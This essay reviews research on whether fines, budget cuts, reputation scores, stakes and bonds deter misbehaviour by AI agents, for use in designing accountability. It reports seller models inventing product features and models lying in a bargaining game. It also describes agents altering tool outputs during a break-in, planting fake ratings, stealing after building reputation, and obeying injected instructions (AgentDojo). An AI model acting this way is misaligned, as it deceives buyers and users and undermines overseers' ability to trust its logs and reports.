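| GPT-4.1-mini | 91% | −0.85 | −0.17 |
| Qwen3-Next-Thinking | 94% | −0.79 | −0.37 |

The rule greatly reduced every model's losses, but none of the ten scored above 0. Much of the improvement probably came from answering fewer questions, regardless of which ones. GPT-5-nano improved most because its stated confidence was so low that the rule withheld nearly all its answers. The rule helped Qwen3-Next-Thinking less, since it was usually wrong but had high stated confidence. On the graduate-level science questions, where the models were more accurate, nine of the ten averaged above 0 across all penalties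 with the rule.

An outside threshold therefore needs confidence figures that match the model's actual success rate. Moon got these figures by asking each model whether its own answer was correct, reading the probability it gave to "yes", and using questions with known answers to convert that probability into a chance of being right. At a threshold of 0.5, a program using these figures released answers to 46% of the questions, and 71% of those answers were right. With the "I abstain" line instead, the models answered only 7% of the questions, and 82% of those answers were right. The outside threshold scored clearly higher because it let through many more correct answers. At thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9, both methods scored about the same as always abstaining.

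The conversion didn't always work on unfamiliar questions. Moon calibrated it on one set of trivia questions and applied it to PopQA, a set that includes many obscure facts. At a threshold of 0.75, the program then released too many answers and did worse than always abstaining. Calibrating on PopQA and applying the result to the trivia questions made the program too cautious, but at a threshold of 0.5 it still did better than the "I abstain" line.

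A software project could use the same method by asking the agent how likely its patch is to be good and withholding the patch if the calibrated figure is below 0.57. It would first need a record of similar patches with known outcomes. For OLMo 3 at a threshold of 0.75, 100 labelled questions were too few to do better than always abstaining, but 200 were enough. Like the selector that Terven and colleagues trained, this method works even if the agent ignores penalties. The figures could become unreliable if a developer later trained the agent to get more patches accepted, because that training would reward it for overstating its confidence.

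### Promised money and preferred outcomes

*Artificial Effort* (Belotti, Coniglio and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a stated reward makes a model work harder or better. The study gave 23 models eight tasks that economists use to measure human effort, such as adding numbers, counting zeros in a table and solving small Sudoku puzzles. The models came from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and were released between February 2025 (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) and March 2026 (GPT-5.4).

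One prompt promised $0.50 for each correct answer, and another said there would be no payment. The models got 68.6% of the answers right with the first prompt and 68.1% with the second, based on 3,680 attempts for each. The difference was not statistically significant. Belotti and colleagues suggest that a model cannot put in more effort, because each query starts the same computing process whatever the prompt says about money.

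This explanation is too strong, since a model can write a longer chain of reasoning or check its work again. But the experiment left little room for either, because it limited each response to 2,048 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) and set models with adjustable reasoning to high effort. On four of the eight tasks, the models already got at least 90% right on average. Nobody paid the money, and a model could not have spent it.

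Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025), in *I'll pay you or I'll kill you*, found that neither threatening models nor offering them tips meaningfully changed their performance on difficult academic tests. Performance on some individual questions changed a lot, but there was no reliable way to predict which ones.

A better test would offer a model something it appears to want. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, first had seven models repeatedly choose between pairs of outcomes, such as saving lives in different countries or funding different policies. The models were DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-5.4 mini, GLM-5.1, Kimi K2.5, MiMo V2.5 Pro, Qwen3.5 9B and Qwen3.6 Plus. Each model's choices were consistent enough to rank the outcomes, and the rankings predicted 94% of further choices.

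The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical failures, and translations for a supposed competition. The prompt said that if the model's entry won, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome, one the model had ranked either high or low. Three other models judged the entries without knowing which outcome the prompt had offered. Excluding ties, they preferred the entry written for the high-ranked outcome 51.2% of the time (95% confidence interval 48.7% to 53.6%), which is consistent with chance.

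The same models wrote better entries when the prompt simply urged them to do well. The judges preferred those entries 76.8% of the time, and the improvement was statistically significant in 25 of 28 combinations of model and task. The entries also tended to be longer, which the judges favoured, so the real gain in quality may be smaller. Still, the models had room to improve, and offering them a preferred outcome didn't lead them to do so. Telling a coding agent to rerun the tests and check every function call may do more good than warning it that bad patches will lose it points.

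### Penalties that change the best choice

Some stated penalties do change what models do. In *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent*, Zaman, Nordby and Heiding (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Llama 3.3 70B in six simulated settings. In one, two agents bargained over 100 tokens, which were units of value. Each agent knew how much the tokens were worth to it and announced a figure. The game divided the tokens in proportion to the two figures, so an agent could get more by exaggerating.

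The penalty for misstating the value was 0, 80 or 250 points. A penalty of 80 roughly cancelled the gain from lying in the most unequal pairs, and 250 made every lie a net loss. At 250, the five models that reason before answering almost stopped lying. Llama, the only model that doesn't reason first, hardly changed. It lied in 9.5% of cases overall, close to Claude's 11.9%, so it wasn't simply more honest to begin with.

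In four of the other settings, the stated incentive had little effect. These incentives either multiplied the score the agent was already pursuing or restated its performance measure. Zaman and colleagues conclude that an incentive has to be part of the task's reward structure and that stating it in the prompt is not enough.

The contrast is less sharp than that conclusion suggests. The models' weights were fixed, so they could respond to the bargaining penalty only by reading about it. That penalty also changed which choice was best. Multiplying every payoff by the same number doesn't, so even an agent that followed its score perfectly would ignore the multiplier. The results support stating a penalty that makes the bad choice worse than the alternative, but they are little evidence about whether the prompt is the right place for it.

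This doesn't explain why the models tested by Wang and colleagues kept answering, since the penalty in that study also changed the best choice. One likely reason is that a bargaining agent knows its true valuation, and therefore knows when it is lying, while a model answering an exam question has to estimate its chance of being wrong and compare that estimate with a threshold. If this is the reason, a stated charge is more likely to stop a coding agent from claiming to have run tests that it skipped than from submitting a patch it wrongly believes is good. The two studies also tested different models, and no study has given both tests to the same ones.

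### The argument that capable agents will respond

Some legal scholars expect capable agents to respond to penalties much as companies do. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) observe that agents already adapt to obstacles and costs. If a tool is missing, an agent looks for another, and if the hardware is slow, it moves the work to the cloud. A legal penalty is one more cost, so an agent pursuing a goal should take it into account, even if its training never covered that penalty.

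The argument requires that the penalty help or hinder the agent's goal and that the agent learn about it while running. These conditions explain some of the negative results. An unpaid promise of $0.50 doesn't help a model solve a Sudoku puzzle, so the model has no reason to respond. The bargaining penalty reduced the score that the agents were pursuing, and most of them responded.

The results on abstention are harder to reconcile with the argument. The prompts made the score the goal and stated the penalty clearly, but the models still made choices that lowered their expected score. Arbel and colleagues acknowledge that today's agents don't always adapt well, and expect them to improve because companies profit from more capable ones. They also offer an interactive simulation that lets readers change legal incentives and watch real language models respond. The simulation is useful for showing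 that models can respond, but measuring how reliably they do would require repeated trials against a control group.

The evidence also needs updating as models improve. Moon tested only small open models, and Wang and colleagues tested mostly smaller or cheaper models from 2025. The bargaining experiment used some of the strongest models available in the first half of 2026, and most of them responded clearly. None of these studies covers the strongest models of late 2026.

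Arbel and colleagues also argue that money and computing power are useful for almost any goal, so taking them away gives the law some leverage over an agent whatever its goal. They propose that companies run by AI agents hold those resources, but an operator can apply the same idea on a smaller scale by cutting an agent's budget.

### Two effects of a budget deduction

A *budget deduction* takes away some of an agent's tokens, turns, computing time or spending rights after a proved failure. An ordinary charge for computing, by contrast, applies whether the agent's work is good or bad. Most harm appears only after the run has ended, so the deduction usually has to come from an allowance that lasts across runs, such as a weekly limit for everything submitted under one account.

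A deduction can have two effects. It may deter the agent from submitting doubtful work, if the agent takes the possible loss into account. It also reduces how much the agent can submit afterwards, whether or not the agent considers the loss. Criminologists make the same distinction for prison, which may deter people from crime and also prevents prisoners from committing burglaries while they are locked up.

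The second effect can be calculated in the patch example. Suppose an agent ignores the deductions and submits everything, and its budget runs out after three traced harms. Each bad patch has a 15% chance (0.3 × 0.5) of causing a deduction. The table compares three agents, assuming that traced harms are discovered immediately.

| Share of the agent's patches that are good | Average submissions before the budget runs out | Good patches accepted | Bad patches accepted | Total benefit to users |
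|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 22 | 2 | 6 | −220 |
| 50% | 40 | 18 | 6 | −60 |
| 90% | 200 | 162 | 6 | 1,380 |

Because half of the harms are traced, three deductions correspond to an average of six accepted bad patches for each agent. The limit on deductions therefore roughly caps the harm at about 240 points, even if nobody knows how good the agent is. The best agent does far more useful work before reaching the limit.

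Delay raises that ceiling. If the worst agent submits ten patches a day and each harm takes three weeks to appear, it can submit another 210 patches before the project learns of the third traced harm. The gate would accept about 57 bad patches from those 210. A quota of 30 submissions in any three weeks would cut that number to about 8. When harm is slow to appear, the project therefore needs a limit on submissions as well as a deduction after failures.

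A budget that never refills also removes good agents eventually. The agent with 90% good patches uses up its budget after about 200 submissions, although each further patch would benefit users by an average of 6.9 points. The project could restore one deduction for about every 16 submissions. An agent whose patches average more than a 0.57 chance of being good would then regain budget faster than it lost it. The project would have to exclude trivial patches from the count, or an agent could restore its budget by correcting spelling in comments.

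Even with refills, the budget limits an agent according to the average quality of its patches. An agent that ignores deductions will keep submitting its worst patches along with its best until the budget runs out. Deductions can deter it from submitting doubtful patches only if it knows about them before it submits and needs the budget for something later. An agent that runs once to submit a single patch has little use for next week's budget.

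### Experiments with budgets and bankruptcy

A deduction can deter an agent only if the agent's choices depend on how much budget it has. In *EcoAgent-Bench*, Wu, Gong and colleagues (2026) found little sign that they do. They gave agents questions, a stated budget and a list of tools with prices, such as 18 units for a local search and 260 for a deep research tool.

For 115 of the questions, the agent needed the deep research tool, and reaching the answer took about 322 units of budget. GPT-5.4 never used the tool when its budget was 202, which was too small to reach the answer. It used the tool once with a budget of 370 and three times with 644. For 72 other questions, a search that used little of the budget was enough. Gemini 2.5 Pro unnecessarily used deep research on 1.4% of these questions with the smallest budget and 19.4% with the largest.

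A stated budget didn't reliably limit spending either. In the main test, Gemini went over its budget on 99% of the questions that needed only a cheap search, and Claude Sonnet did so on 74%. To limit an agent's capacity, the operator needs a program that stops the spending. Wu and colleagues also tested newer models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, but didn't record which priced tools they chose, so the results don't show whether those models manage a budget better.

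Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, fined agents for errors and removed those that ran out of money. Each simulated market had 20 agents, all running Claude Sonnet 4.6 but with different system prompts (the standing instructions a model receives before each task). Over 25 rounds, the agents answered arithmetic problems with five-digit numbers. Each agent started with 1,000 units, earned 100 for every answer, right or wrong, and was fined 500 for each wrong one. It therefore had to be right at least 80% of the time to avoid losing money on average. An agent that was always wrong went bankrupt in the third round. A new agent then replaced it, with a rewritten copy of the prompt from one of the five most profitable agents.

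Average accuracy rose from 37% in the first round to 94% in the last. The market removed prompts that led to wrong answers and copied ones that led to right answers, such as those with instructions to double-check calculations. The agents had no information about the fines, no feedback and no memory of earlier rounds, so the improvement was not due to deterrence. Some of it may have come from the rewriting itself. In a comparison group with no money, where the researchers removed two agents at random each round, accuracy rose from 38% to 67%, although that rise was not statistically significant.

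A company that replaces failing agents with copies of successful ones could get a similar benefit even if no agent changes its behavior when charged. But the experiment doesn't show whether fines would also remove agents that sensibly abstain, because its agents answered every question. It also relied on immediate and perfect detection of errors.

In a second market, Pilgrim and colleagues charged agents 1 unit for each token they wrote and didn't fine them for mistakes. Average token use fell from 309 to 160, and accuracy fell from 37% to 10%. The surviving prompts told agents to show no reasoning and answer quickly. Charging agents for computing can therefore have the opposite effect to charging them for harm, because checking an answer uses tokens. A project that wants careful patches should at least avoid charging agents for running tests.

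Neither of these experiments isolates deterrence, and no published experiment with budget deductions seems to do so. A test could tell half the copies of one agent that proved failures will reduce their budget, then make the deductions for half of the informed copies and half of the uninformed ones. All copies would need the option to abstain. If the informed copies withheld more bad work than the uninformed ones before any budget was deducted, that would show deterrence. If uninformed copies caused less harm only after losing budget, the cause would be their reduced capacity. Counting the good work that each group withheld, or lacked the budget to submit, would show how much good work was lost to each effect.

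## Reputation as something to lose

A public reputation score can have a similar effect to a budget deduction, but it doesn't need an operator who can cut the agent's allowance. When a proved failure lowers the score, some buyers go elsewhere, and the agent's owner loses the profit on the work they would have sent.

The size of this charge depends on how much work the agent has to lose. If the owner makes an average profit of 2 points per job, a charge of 100, the right amount in the patch example, equals the profit from 50 jobs. An agent with 1,000 jobs a month loses that many if its work falls by 5% for one month, but an agent with ten jobs a month would have to lose all its work for five months. An agent whose owner plans to retire it next week loses almost nothing, however much harm it has done.

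A low score also does not hurt an agent if buyers ignore it, and language models acting as buyers may do so. *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026) simulates markets in which an expert both diagnoses a customer's problem and sells the treatment, as a car mechanic does. Repeated dealings hardly restrained dishonest experts, because the customers, who were also language models, did not enforce honesty. *CoopEval* (2026), a benchmark of cooperation between models, found that reputation sustained cooperation much less well than repeated play with the same partner. Models even cooperated less with partners that had cooperated in the previous round than with partners with no history.

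### Sellers that invent product features

*Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested a reputation charge in a simulated online market where, by design, a lower score meant fewer sales. The market was built from the catalogues of 3,350 real brands. Each of the 30 sellers was a language model that wrote a product listing and revised it over several rounds. The seller saw its rivals' listings and some of the product's true features. Buyers favoured listings with more desirable features, so a seller could win sales by claiming that an ordinary jacket was waterproof. The fabrication rate is the share of added features that the product's full record did not support.

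Telling the sellers to be honest did little to prevent fabrication. Across six wordings of the instruction, fabrication rates ranged from 43% to 93% when the prompt also stressed beating competitors. The lowest rates, 43% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 48% for GPT-4.1 mini, came from a warning that false claims would draw complaints and damage the seller's reputation. With the same warning, the rates for Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B were still 81% and 72%.

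The platform in this market cannot check the claims. It sees only each seller's complaint rate, which is a poor guide because some misled buyers never complain and some satisfied buyers complain by mistake. Each seller has a reputation *r* between 0 and 1, which it sees as a star rating. Every round, the reputation recovers part of the way towards 1 and then falls by a penalty. Yang and colleagues call their penalty rule CARP:

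penalty = *c* × (1 + *s* × *r*) × (*D* − *T*), or zero if *D* is below *T*

Here *D* is the complaint rate, *T* is a tolerance, *c* sets the overall strength, and *s* sets how much faster a highly rated seller loses reputation.

The tolerance protects honest sellers from mistaken complaints. Under a flat penalty of *c* × *D*, every mistaken complaint lowers an honest seller's reputation, and a penalty strong enough to deter liars lowers it a lot. CARP ignores complaints up to a level slightly above the rate of mistaken ones. In the experiments, about 5% of satisfied buyers complained and the tolerance was about 7.5%. A platform that doesn't know the rate of mistaken complaints can estimate it from the sellers with the fewest complaints, as long as nearly honest sellers are the largest group in the market.

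The penalty rises with reputation because buyers examine a trusted seller's claims less closely, so the same lie draws fewer complaints. This applies the detection multiplier to reputation instead of money. The experiments set *s* to 3.6, so a seller with a perfect score loses 4.6 times as much as one with a score near zero for the same excess complaints. If 20% of a seller's buyers complain, the excess is 12.5 percentage points, and the penalty is 0.575*c* for a seller with a perfect score and 0.35*c* for one with a score of 0.5. The platform can't measure from complaints how much detection weakens as reputation grows, so Yang and colleagues had to assume a figure.

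### What happened to honest sellers

The table shows how much of their sales honest sellers kept under each rule.

| Rule | Sales that honest sellers kept |
|---|---|
| No penalty | 100% |
| Flat penalty on all complaints | 91% |
| Average that gives recent complaints more weight | 96% |
| Average over the seller's whole history | 96% |
| Alarm when complaints build up past a limit | 96% |
| CARP without the tolerance | 89% |
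| CARP | 100% |

CARP also gave the best overall result with all four models, counting both the buyers misled by false claims and the sales that honest sellers lost. Some of that benefit doesn't require sellers to behave differently, because a dishonest seller with a low score reaches fewer buyers. A budget deduction limits a bad agent's output in the same way.

The 100% figure would be hard to match for sellers with few customers. An honest seller with 20 sales, each with a 5% chance of a mistaken complaint, has a 26% chance of getting at least two complaints, which would put it over the tolerance. With 1,000 sales, the chance of going over is below one in a thousand. A platform could avoid most of these wrongful charges by waiting for more sales before it updates a small seller's score.

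The tolerance also lets sellers lie a little without losing their reputation. When the researchers told the seller models about the tolerance and asked them to stay just below it, the models misjudged the limit, invented far too much and lost their reputation. A liar that calculated perfectly would do better, but would still mislead only 2.3% of buyers. That figure rises to 8.8% if only 30% of misled buyers complain, and to 12.5% if mistaken complaints rise to 20%. The rule fails when dishonest listings draw hardly more complaints than honest ones.

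Software projects would have a noisier signal than this market. If a project counted every later bug fix in the same files as a complaint, about 19% of its good merges would receive one, at the rates that Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found. If the project lowered an agent's score only when complaints exceeded 29% of the agent's merges, about one and a half times that rate, about 12% of the merges could be faulty before the score fell, even if every faulty merge drew a fix. Checking which fixes repair a real fault would be more useful than a larger penalty.

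### The penalty alone barely changed behaviour

Yang and colleagues compared four groups to test whether the penalty made sellers more honest. Some groups received a short note in the rounds after the matching seller's score dropped in the fourth group.

| Group | Did complaints lower the score? | Note to the seller | Fall in the fabrication rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | No | None | – |
| B | No | Neutral advice to review its work | −4 to +2 percentage points, compared with A |
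| C | Yes | Neutral advice to review its work | About 0, compared with B |
| D | Yes | Its score fell, so reverse the last change | 57 and 62 points for the two open models, 17 and 34 for the two closed ones, compared with B |

The sellers in group C could see their score and sales fall, and their instructions said that sales depended on reputation, but they kept inventing features at almost the same rate as sellers who lost nothing. Only the note in group D, which the researchers call SPARC, made a large difference. It told the seller that whatever it had changed in its last listing was hurting the seller, and it never mentioned honesty.

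The figures in the table come from a version of the note that stayed in the prompt after the first drop in score. With that version, fabrication settled at about 20% for Llama and 16% for Gemma. When the note appeared only after each new drop, sellers became more honest, recovered their score, and then started inventing features again.

Yang and colleagues conclude that the sellers became honest out of self-interest, because they fabricated freely when there was no penalty and stopped when it reduced their sales. The experiment doesn't fully establish this. Every group that received the SPARC note also had a real fall in its score, so the sellers may have just obeyed an instruction to undo their last change. A fifth group, given a false report of a falling score, would help separate the two explanations.

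The wording and timing of the message mattered. Another set of sellers read in every round that unsupported claims lead to complaints, a lower reputation and fewer sales. Many gave this as a reason for removing a claim, but their fabrication rate stayed near 50%, compared with 6% to 31% for sellers with the SPARC note. This gap between stated reasons and behavior resembles the one Wang and colleagues found between stated confidence and abstention.

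A project that scores coding agents could send a similar note when it reverts a patch. But in the simulated market, complaints arrived in the same round as the lie, so the seller's last change was usually at fault. If a patch causes trouble weeks later, the project would have to work out which patch was responsible and what was wrong with it before writing the note, just as it would before imposing a fine.

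All four models date from December 2024 to mid-2025 and are well behind the strongest models of late 2026. A newer model might connect a falling score with its own false claims without a note. Most models in Zaman and colleagues' bargaining game did respond to a penalty, but the prompt explicitly stated the penalty.

### Lighter penalties for trusted auditors

*TRUST* (Huang, Tan and colleagues, 2025), a framework for checking the reasoning of language models, applies the opposite rule and gives auditors with a better reputation a lighter penalty. It divides a model's reasoning into small steps and has people, language models and ordinary programs vote on whether each step is sound. These auditors correspond to part of the gate that patches must pass, so the penalty falls on the reviewer instead of the proposer. A later version, *TRUST* (2026), keeps the link between reputation and penalties.

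Each human auditor has a reputation between 0 and 1 that rises after a correct vote and falls after a wrong one. A wrong vote may also lead to *slashing*, the loss of part of a deposit. In Huang and colleagues' example, an auditor earns 6 points for a correct vote and loses 8 if slashed. The chance of slashing after a wrong vote is 50% for an auditor with a reputation of 0 and 20% for one with a reputation of 1. On average, the first auditor therefore loses 4 points for a wrong vote and the second loses 1.6.

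Honest auditors in this example are wrong 30% of the time. Even at the highest slashing rate, they earn an average of 0.7 × 6 − 0.3 × 0.5 × 8 = 3 points per vote. An auditor who always votes wrongly soon loses 4 points per vote. Over a day of 1,440 votes, an honest auditor has a negligible chance of ending up with a loss.

CARP penalises trusted sellers more for each detected harm because it assumes that a good reputation makes harm harder to detect, whereas TRUST assumes that wrong votes are equally easy to recognise whoever casts them. Under TRUST's assumption, a good record is mainly evidence that the mistake was honest, which justifies leniency. CARP deals with honest error through the tolerance, and TRUST does so by rewarding correct votes enough to cover occasional penalties.

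For coding agents, the assumption behind CARP seems more accurate if maintainers read a trusted agent's patches less carefully. A TRUST-style discount would then reduce the penalty for the agents whose harmful patches are least likely to be caught. Projects that review every patch equally closely would have a better case for leniency.

The payments in TRUST also reward auditors who do no work. Huang and colleagues estimate that 70% to 85% of reasoning steps are correct, so an auditor who approves everything is usually right. If 80% are correct, this auditor's reputation settles at about 0.8, and the auditor earns an average of 4.4 points per vote. An honest auditor who reads the steps and is right 70% of the time earns only 3.5.

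Huang and colleagues propose planting steps with known errors to catch such auditors. With these numbers, one step in eight would have to contain a planted error just to bring the lazy auditor's earnings down to the honest one's. The framework can also be used to detect auditors whose approval rate stays the same on easy and hard steps, and this would require fewer planted errors.

### Starting again under a new name

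A low reputation score penalises an agent only while it keeps its name. *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) analyses what happens when people can drop a name and take another for free. In its model, players meet in random pairs and each chooses to cooperate or cheat. If both cooperate, each earns 1 point. If only one cheats, the cheater earns 2 and the cooperator loses 1. If both cheat, neither earns anything. Everyone can see the history of each name.

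If names are permanent, players can sustain cooperation by refusing to cooperate for one round with anyone who has just cheated. But if new names are free, a cheat can avoid this punishment by returning as a newcomer. Players could instead threaten to all stop cooperating after any cheating, but in a large group someone would soon make a mistake and end cooperation for everyone.

A sturdier arrangement is to impose dues on newcomers. Established players cheat newcomers some of the time, and newcomers put up with it until they have a record of their own. Nobody then wants to abandon a good name, because starting under a new one means being cheated again. But genuine newcomers are cheated too. If a share *α* of players leaves each round and newcomers replace them, the dues reduce the average gain from cooperation by *α*/(2 − *α*), which is about 1% when 2% leave and 11% when 20% do. Friedman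 and Resnick prove that no other arrangement does much better in a large group where players occasionally make mistakes.

New coding agents could accept lower prices or stricter review until they build a reputation. This would be a heavy burden if developers released a new version every few months and each one had to start again. Letting a new version keep the old name avoids this burden, but its score would then be based on the work of the model it replaced.

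An entry fee for each new name has a different drawback, because a fee high enough to deter rich players from cheating can keep poor players out. Suppose players stay for ten rounds on average, so taking part is worth at most 10 points to each. Suppose also that a rich player minds a fee only a hundredth as much as a poor one. If cheating once gains 1 extra point, the fee must be at least 100 to deter a rich player, which is ten times the most a poor player could gain by joining.

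Friedman and Resnick's preferred solution is an identifier that each person can obtain only once. An intermediary checks who the person is and certifies a pseudonym without seeing it, using a cryptographic technique called a *blind signature*. Other players can then trust that the pseudonym's owner has no second one, though they don't learn the owner's real name.

This solution doesn't carry over directly to AI agents. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) points out that schemes for proving somebody is a unique person rely on their body or social connections, while anyone can copy an agent at almost no cost. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) proposes tying every agent to a verified human owner, so others can see when several agents belong to the same person. A bad record could then follow the owner from one agent to the next.

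### A registry with cheap names and cheap ratings

The ERC-8004 registry of AI agents shows what happens without such a link. ERC-8004 is a standard for recording agents' identities and ratings on a blockchain, a shared public ledger. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) collected its records on three blockchains up to May 2026 and found more than 170,000 registered agents. Depending on the blockchain, only 3% to 15% of the agents had a valid registration file that listed a working service.

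The registry bars owners from rating their own agents, but an owner can get around this by opening another account. At least 98.7% of the ratings on each blockchain came with no evidence of a payment or a completed task. A typical agent needed only one more top rating to raise its average above 90 out of 100, at a median cost of 5.5 cents on Ethereum and less than half a cent on the other two. A rival could ruin a good score just as cheaply, because the registry accepts extreme negative numbers, and a single one can drag down the average.

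Xiong and colleagues flagged 59% to 91% of reviewers, depending on the blockchain, as probably belonging to coordinated groups. Removing those reviewers' ratings left 16% of rated agents on Ethereum, 78% on BNB Smart Chain and 87% on Base with no ratings. They identified the groups by tracing accounts to a common source of money, which is only indirect evidence of common control. But accounts in the largest groups also gave many agents the same scores and labels, as automated reviewers would.

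On a registry like this, a falling score is weak evidence of harm. Xiong and colleagues recommend requiring proof of a real transaction for each rating, using medians instead of averages, and limiting the influence of each owner instead of each account.

### When a good reputation is worth cashing in

Even an accurate score can fail to deter theft, because a good reputation brings an agent more business and so more to steal. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) models an agent that can work honestly for a fee, or take what customers have entrusted to it and start again under a new name. How much business the agent attracts depends on its score and the length of its record.

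The choice is easiest to calculate when reputation changes very slowly. With the model's baseline figures, an agent that handles 100 points of business per period earns a fee of 6. It could instead steal 70, pay 5 to set up a new identity, and restart with 1 point of business per period.

Suppose the owner values income in the next period at 90% of income now. Honest work is then worth 6 / (1 − 0.9) = 60 points in total. Stealing is worth 70 − 5, plus about half a point from the new identity's future fees, or 65.5, so the agent does better to steal. An agent with only 20 points of business does better to stay honest, because its future fees are worth 12 and stealing would bring it 9.5. Stealing becomes the better choice above about 45 points of business, so an honest agent turns dishonest once its reputation brings in more than that.

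If the owner is more patient and values next period's income at 95% of this period's, honest work with 100 points of business is worth 120, and stealing is worth only about 66. A growing reputation now strengthens the reason to stay honest. In general, the temptation to steal grows with reputation when *θ* is greater than *f*/(1 − *β*) and shrinks when *θ* is smaller, where *f* is the fee as a share of the business handled, *θ* is the share the agent can steal, and *β* is the value of next period's income relative to this period's.

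A coding agent could exploit its reputation by getting malicious code merged with little review. Reviewing sensitive changes closely, whoever submits them, reduces what the agent can gain. Buyers who pay in advance can limit the size of each payment. *AgentValve* (2026) warns that an agent that bases payments on a global reputation score may put an arbitrarily large sum at risk, because the score sets no limit on the amount.

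Gatta and colleagues also compare forcing an agent to restart under a new name with letting it keep its old name and a damaged score. The forced restart generally deters theft in more situations, because the agent loses its whole record. It is therefore a serious penalty when a reputation takes a long time to rebuild, but not when a few easily earned ratings can replace it.

The model assumes that an agent looks ahead and compares future income with an immediate gain. This fits a calculating owner better than it fits the sellers in group C, which barely reacted as their scores fell. The model also covers only deliberate misconduct, so it doesn't apply to an agent that loses its reputation through honest mistakes.

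### When adding a stake helps or backfires

A *stake* is money that the agent deposits and loses if it steals. In the example with the less patient owner, stealing was worth 65.5 points and honest work 60. Suppose the agent must deposit 10 points, and tying up that money costs it 3% per period, or 0.3 points. Honest work is then worth 5.7 / 0.1 = 57 points, which is more than the roughly 55.5 points from stealing.

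The stake also makes honest work less valuable, because an honest agent has to keep the money tied up in every period. If holding the stake costs enough, a larger stake can increase the temptation to steal. Gatta and colleagues give an example with a fee of 10%, an owner who values next period's income at 95% of this period's, and a holding cost of 7.5% of the stake per period. Each point of stake reduces the gain from stealing by about 1 point, but reduces the value of future honest work by 0.075 / 0.05 = 1.5 points.

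In that example, honest work is worth 200 points and stealing about 96 to an agent with 100 points of business and no stake. A stake of 20 lowers these values to 170 and 76. The advantage of honesty shrinks from 104 points to 94, although the agent still does better by staying honest. For an agent with a lot of business, a stake reduces the advantage of honesty when the holding cost per period is above 1 − *β*, which is 5% here.

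In the slow-reputation case, Gatta and colleagues prove that a larger stake never makes an honest agent start stealing, even when it increases the temptation. They assume in the proof that the agent always earns more in fees than it spends on holding the stake. If the stake were so large that honest work lost money, stealing could become the better choice, but they leave that case to later research.

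A stake can also lower the quality of honest work. In the model, better work earns a higher score and brings in more business, but the agent must raise its stake as its business grows. A higher stake requirement makes the extra business less profitable, so the agent has less reason to spend computing time on quality. Gatta and colleagues therefore recommend the smallest stake that still prevents theft. Paying interest on the stake, or letting agents stake assets that have few other uses, would make honest work less costly without reducing what a thief loses.

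## Bonds, and who pays when the agent owns nothing

A stake deters an agent only if somebody can prove that the agent failed and then take the money. A *bond* is a stake with fixed rules for both steps. Whoever posts the bond makes a promise, deposits money to back it, and loses the money if a complaint succeeds within a set time. Since an agent rarely owns anything, the company that runs it usually makes the deposit.

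*Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues, 2026) describes a working scheme of this kind. Each *provider*, the company that develops and runs an agent, pays claims from its own deposit. Despite the name, no insurer spreads the risk over many agents.

Without such a scheme, a user harmed by an agent depends on the provider's contract or goodwill. OpenAI's and Anthropic's 2025 business terms cap each company's liability at twelve months of fees, with some exceptions. The provider also holds the logs the user would need as evidence, and the agent may have tampered with them. Investigators of the 2026 break-in by OpenAI agents at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, found that agents had altered what their tools returned in about 7% of the transcripts reviewed.

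### From deposit to release

Suppose a provider promises that its email assistant will write only to addresses on a certain list. The bond then goes through six steps:

1. The provider registers the rule, the list and a payout, say 0.1 ether (a digital currency). It deposits a reserve, say 1 ether, in a *smart contract*, a program on a blockchain that holds and pays out money by fixed rules. It can't change the promise or the payout afterwards.
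2. While the agent works, software in the provider's system logs each tool call with its inputs and result. After every entry, it sends the user a signed *hash*, a short fingerprint of the log so far. If anybody later alters an entry, the fingerprint no longer matches. The log itself stays with the provider, because it may contain private data.
3. A user who finds a violation normally has 30 days from the end of the session to file a complaint, and must put down a smaller bond to do so. The contract sets aside 0.1 ether from the reserve.
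4. The provider has three days to send the log to an independent verifier, which compares it with the hashes and runs the rule on it.
5. If the log shows a violation, the user gets the payout and the complaint bond back. If it doesn't, the payout returns to the reserve and the provider keeps the user's bond.
6. The provider can withdraw the promise at any time, but it must wait 30 days and settle all open complaints before it takes back the remaining deposit.

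The user also wins if the provider sends no log, or one that doesn't match the hashes. A missing log therefore costs the provider as much as a proved violation, which removes most of the gain from keeping poor records. This rule doesn't help if the provider never installed the recording software properly, and Hua and colleagues assume that it did.

The complaint bond works like the bug-bounty deposits described earlier. If the payout is 100 points and the user risks 10, a complaint is worth filing when its chance of success is above 9%. Recording adds less than a tenth of a second to each tool call, and blockchain fees are less than one cent per session.

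### How many violations the logs reveal

The researchers tested the scheme on three sets of simulated tasks. In AgentDojo, an attacker hides instructions in text that the agent reads, such as an instruction to send the attacker money. In τ³-bench, agents serve airline and shop customers under a written policy. ClawsBench consists of office tasks. For each set, they turned the rules that a program could check into promises, then checked the logs against them.

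| Test | Runs with a violation | Caught with existing logs | Caught with better logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 427 | 399 (93%) | 399 (93%, not changed) |
| τ³-bench | 274 | 49 (18%) | 164 (60%) |
| ClawsBench | 8 | 3 (38%) | 3 (38%) |
| All | 709 | 451 (64%) | 566 (80%) |

The overall figure depends heavily on the mix of tests. Most of the violating runs come from AgentDojo, where a list of permitted destinations alone catches nearly every successful attack. Customer service rules are harder to check because they often depend on what the customer agreed to, which the ordinary logs recorded only as conversation. When the researchers gave the agent a tool for requesting permission and logged each answer in a fixed format, the share of violating runs caught on τ³-bench more than tripled.

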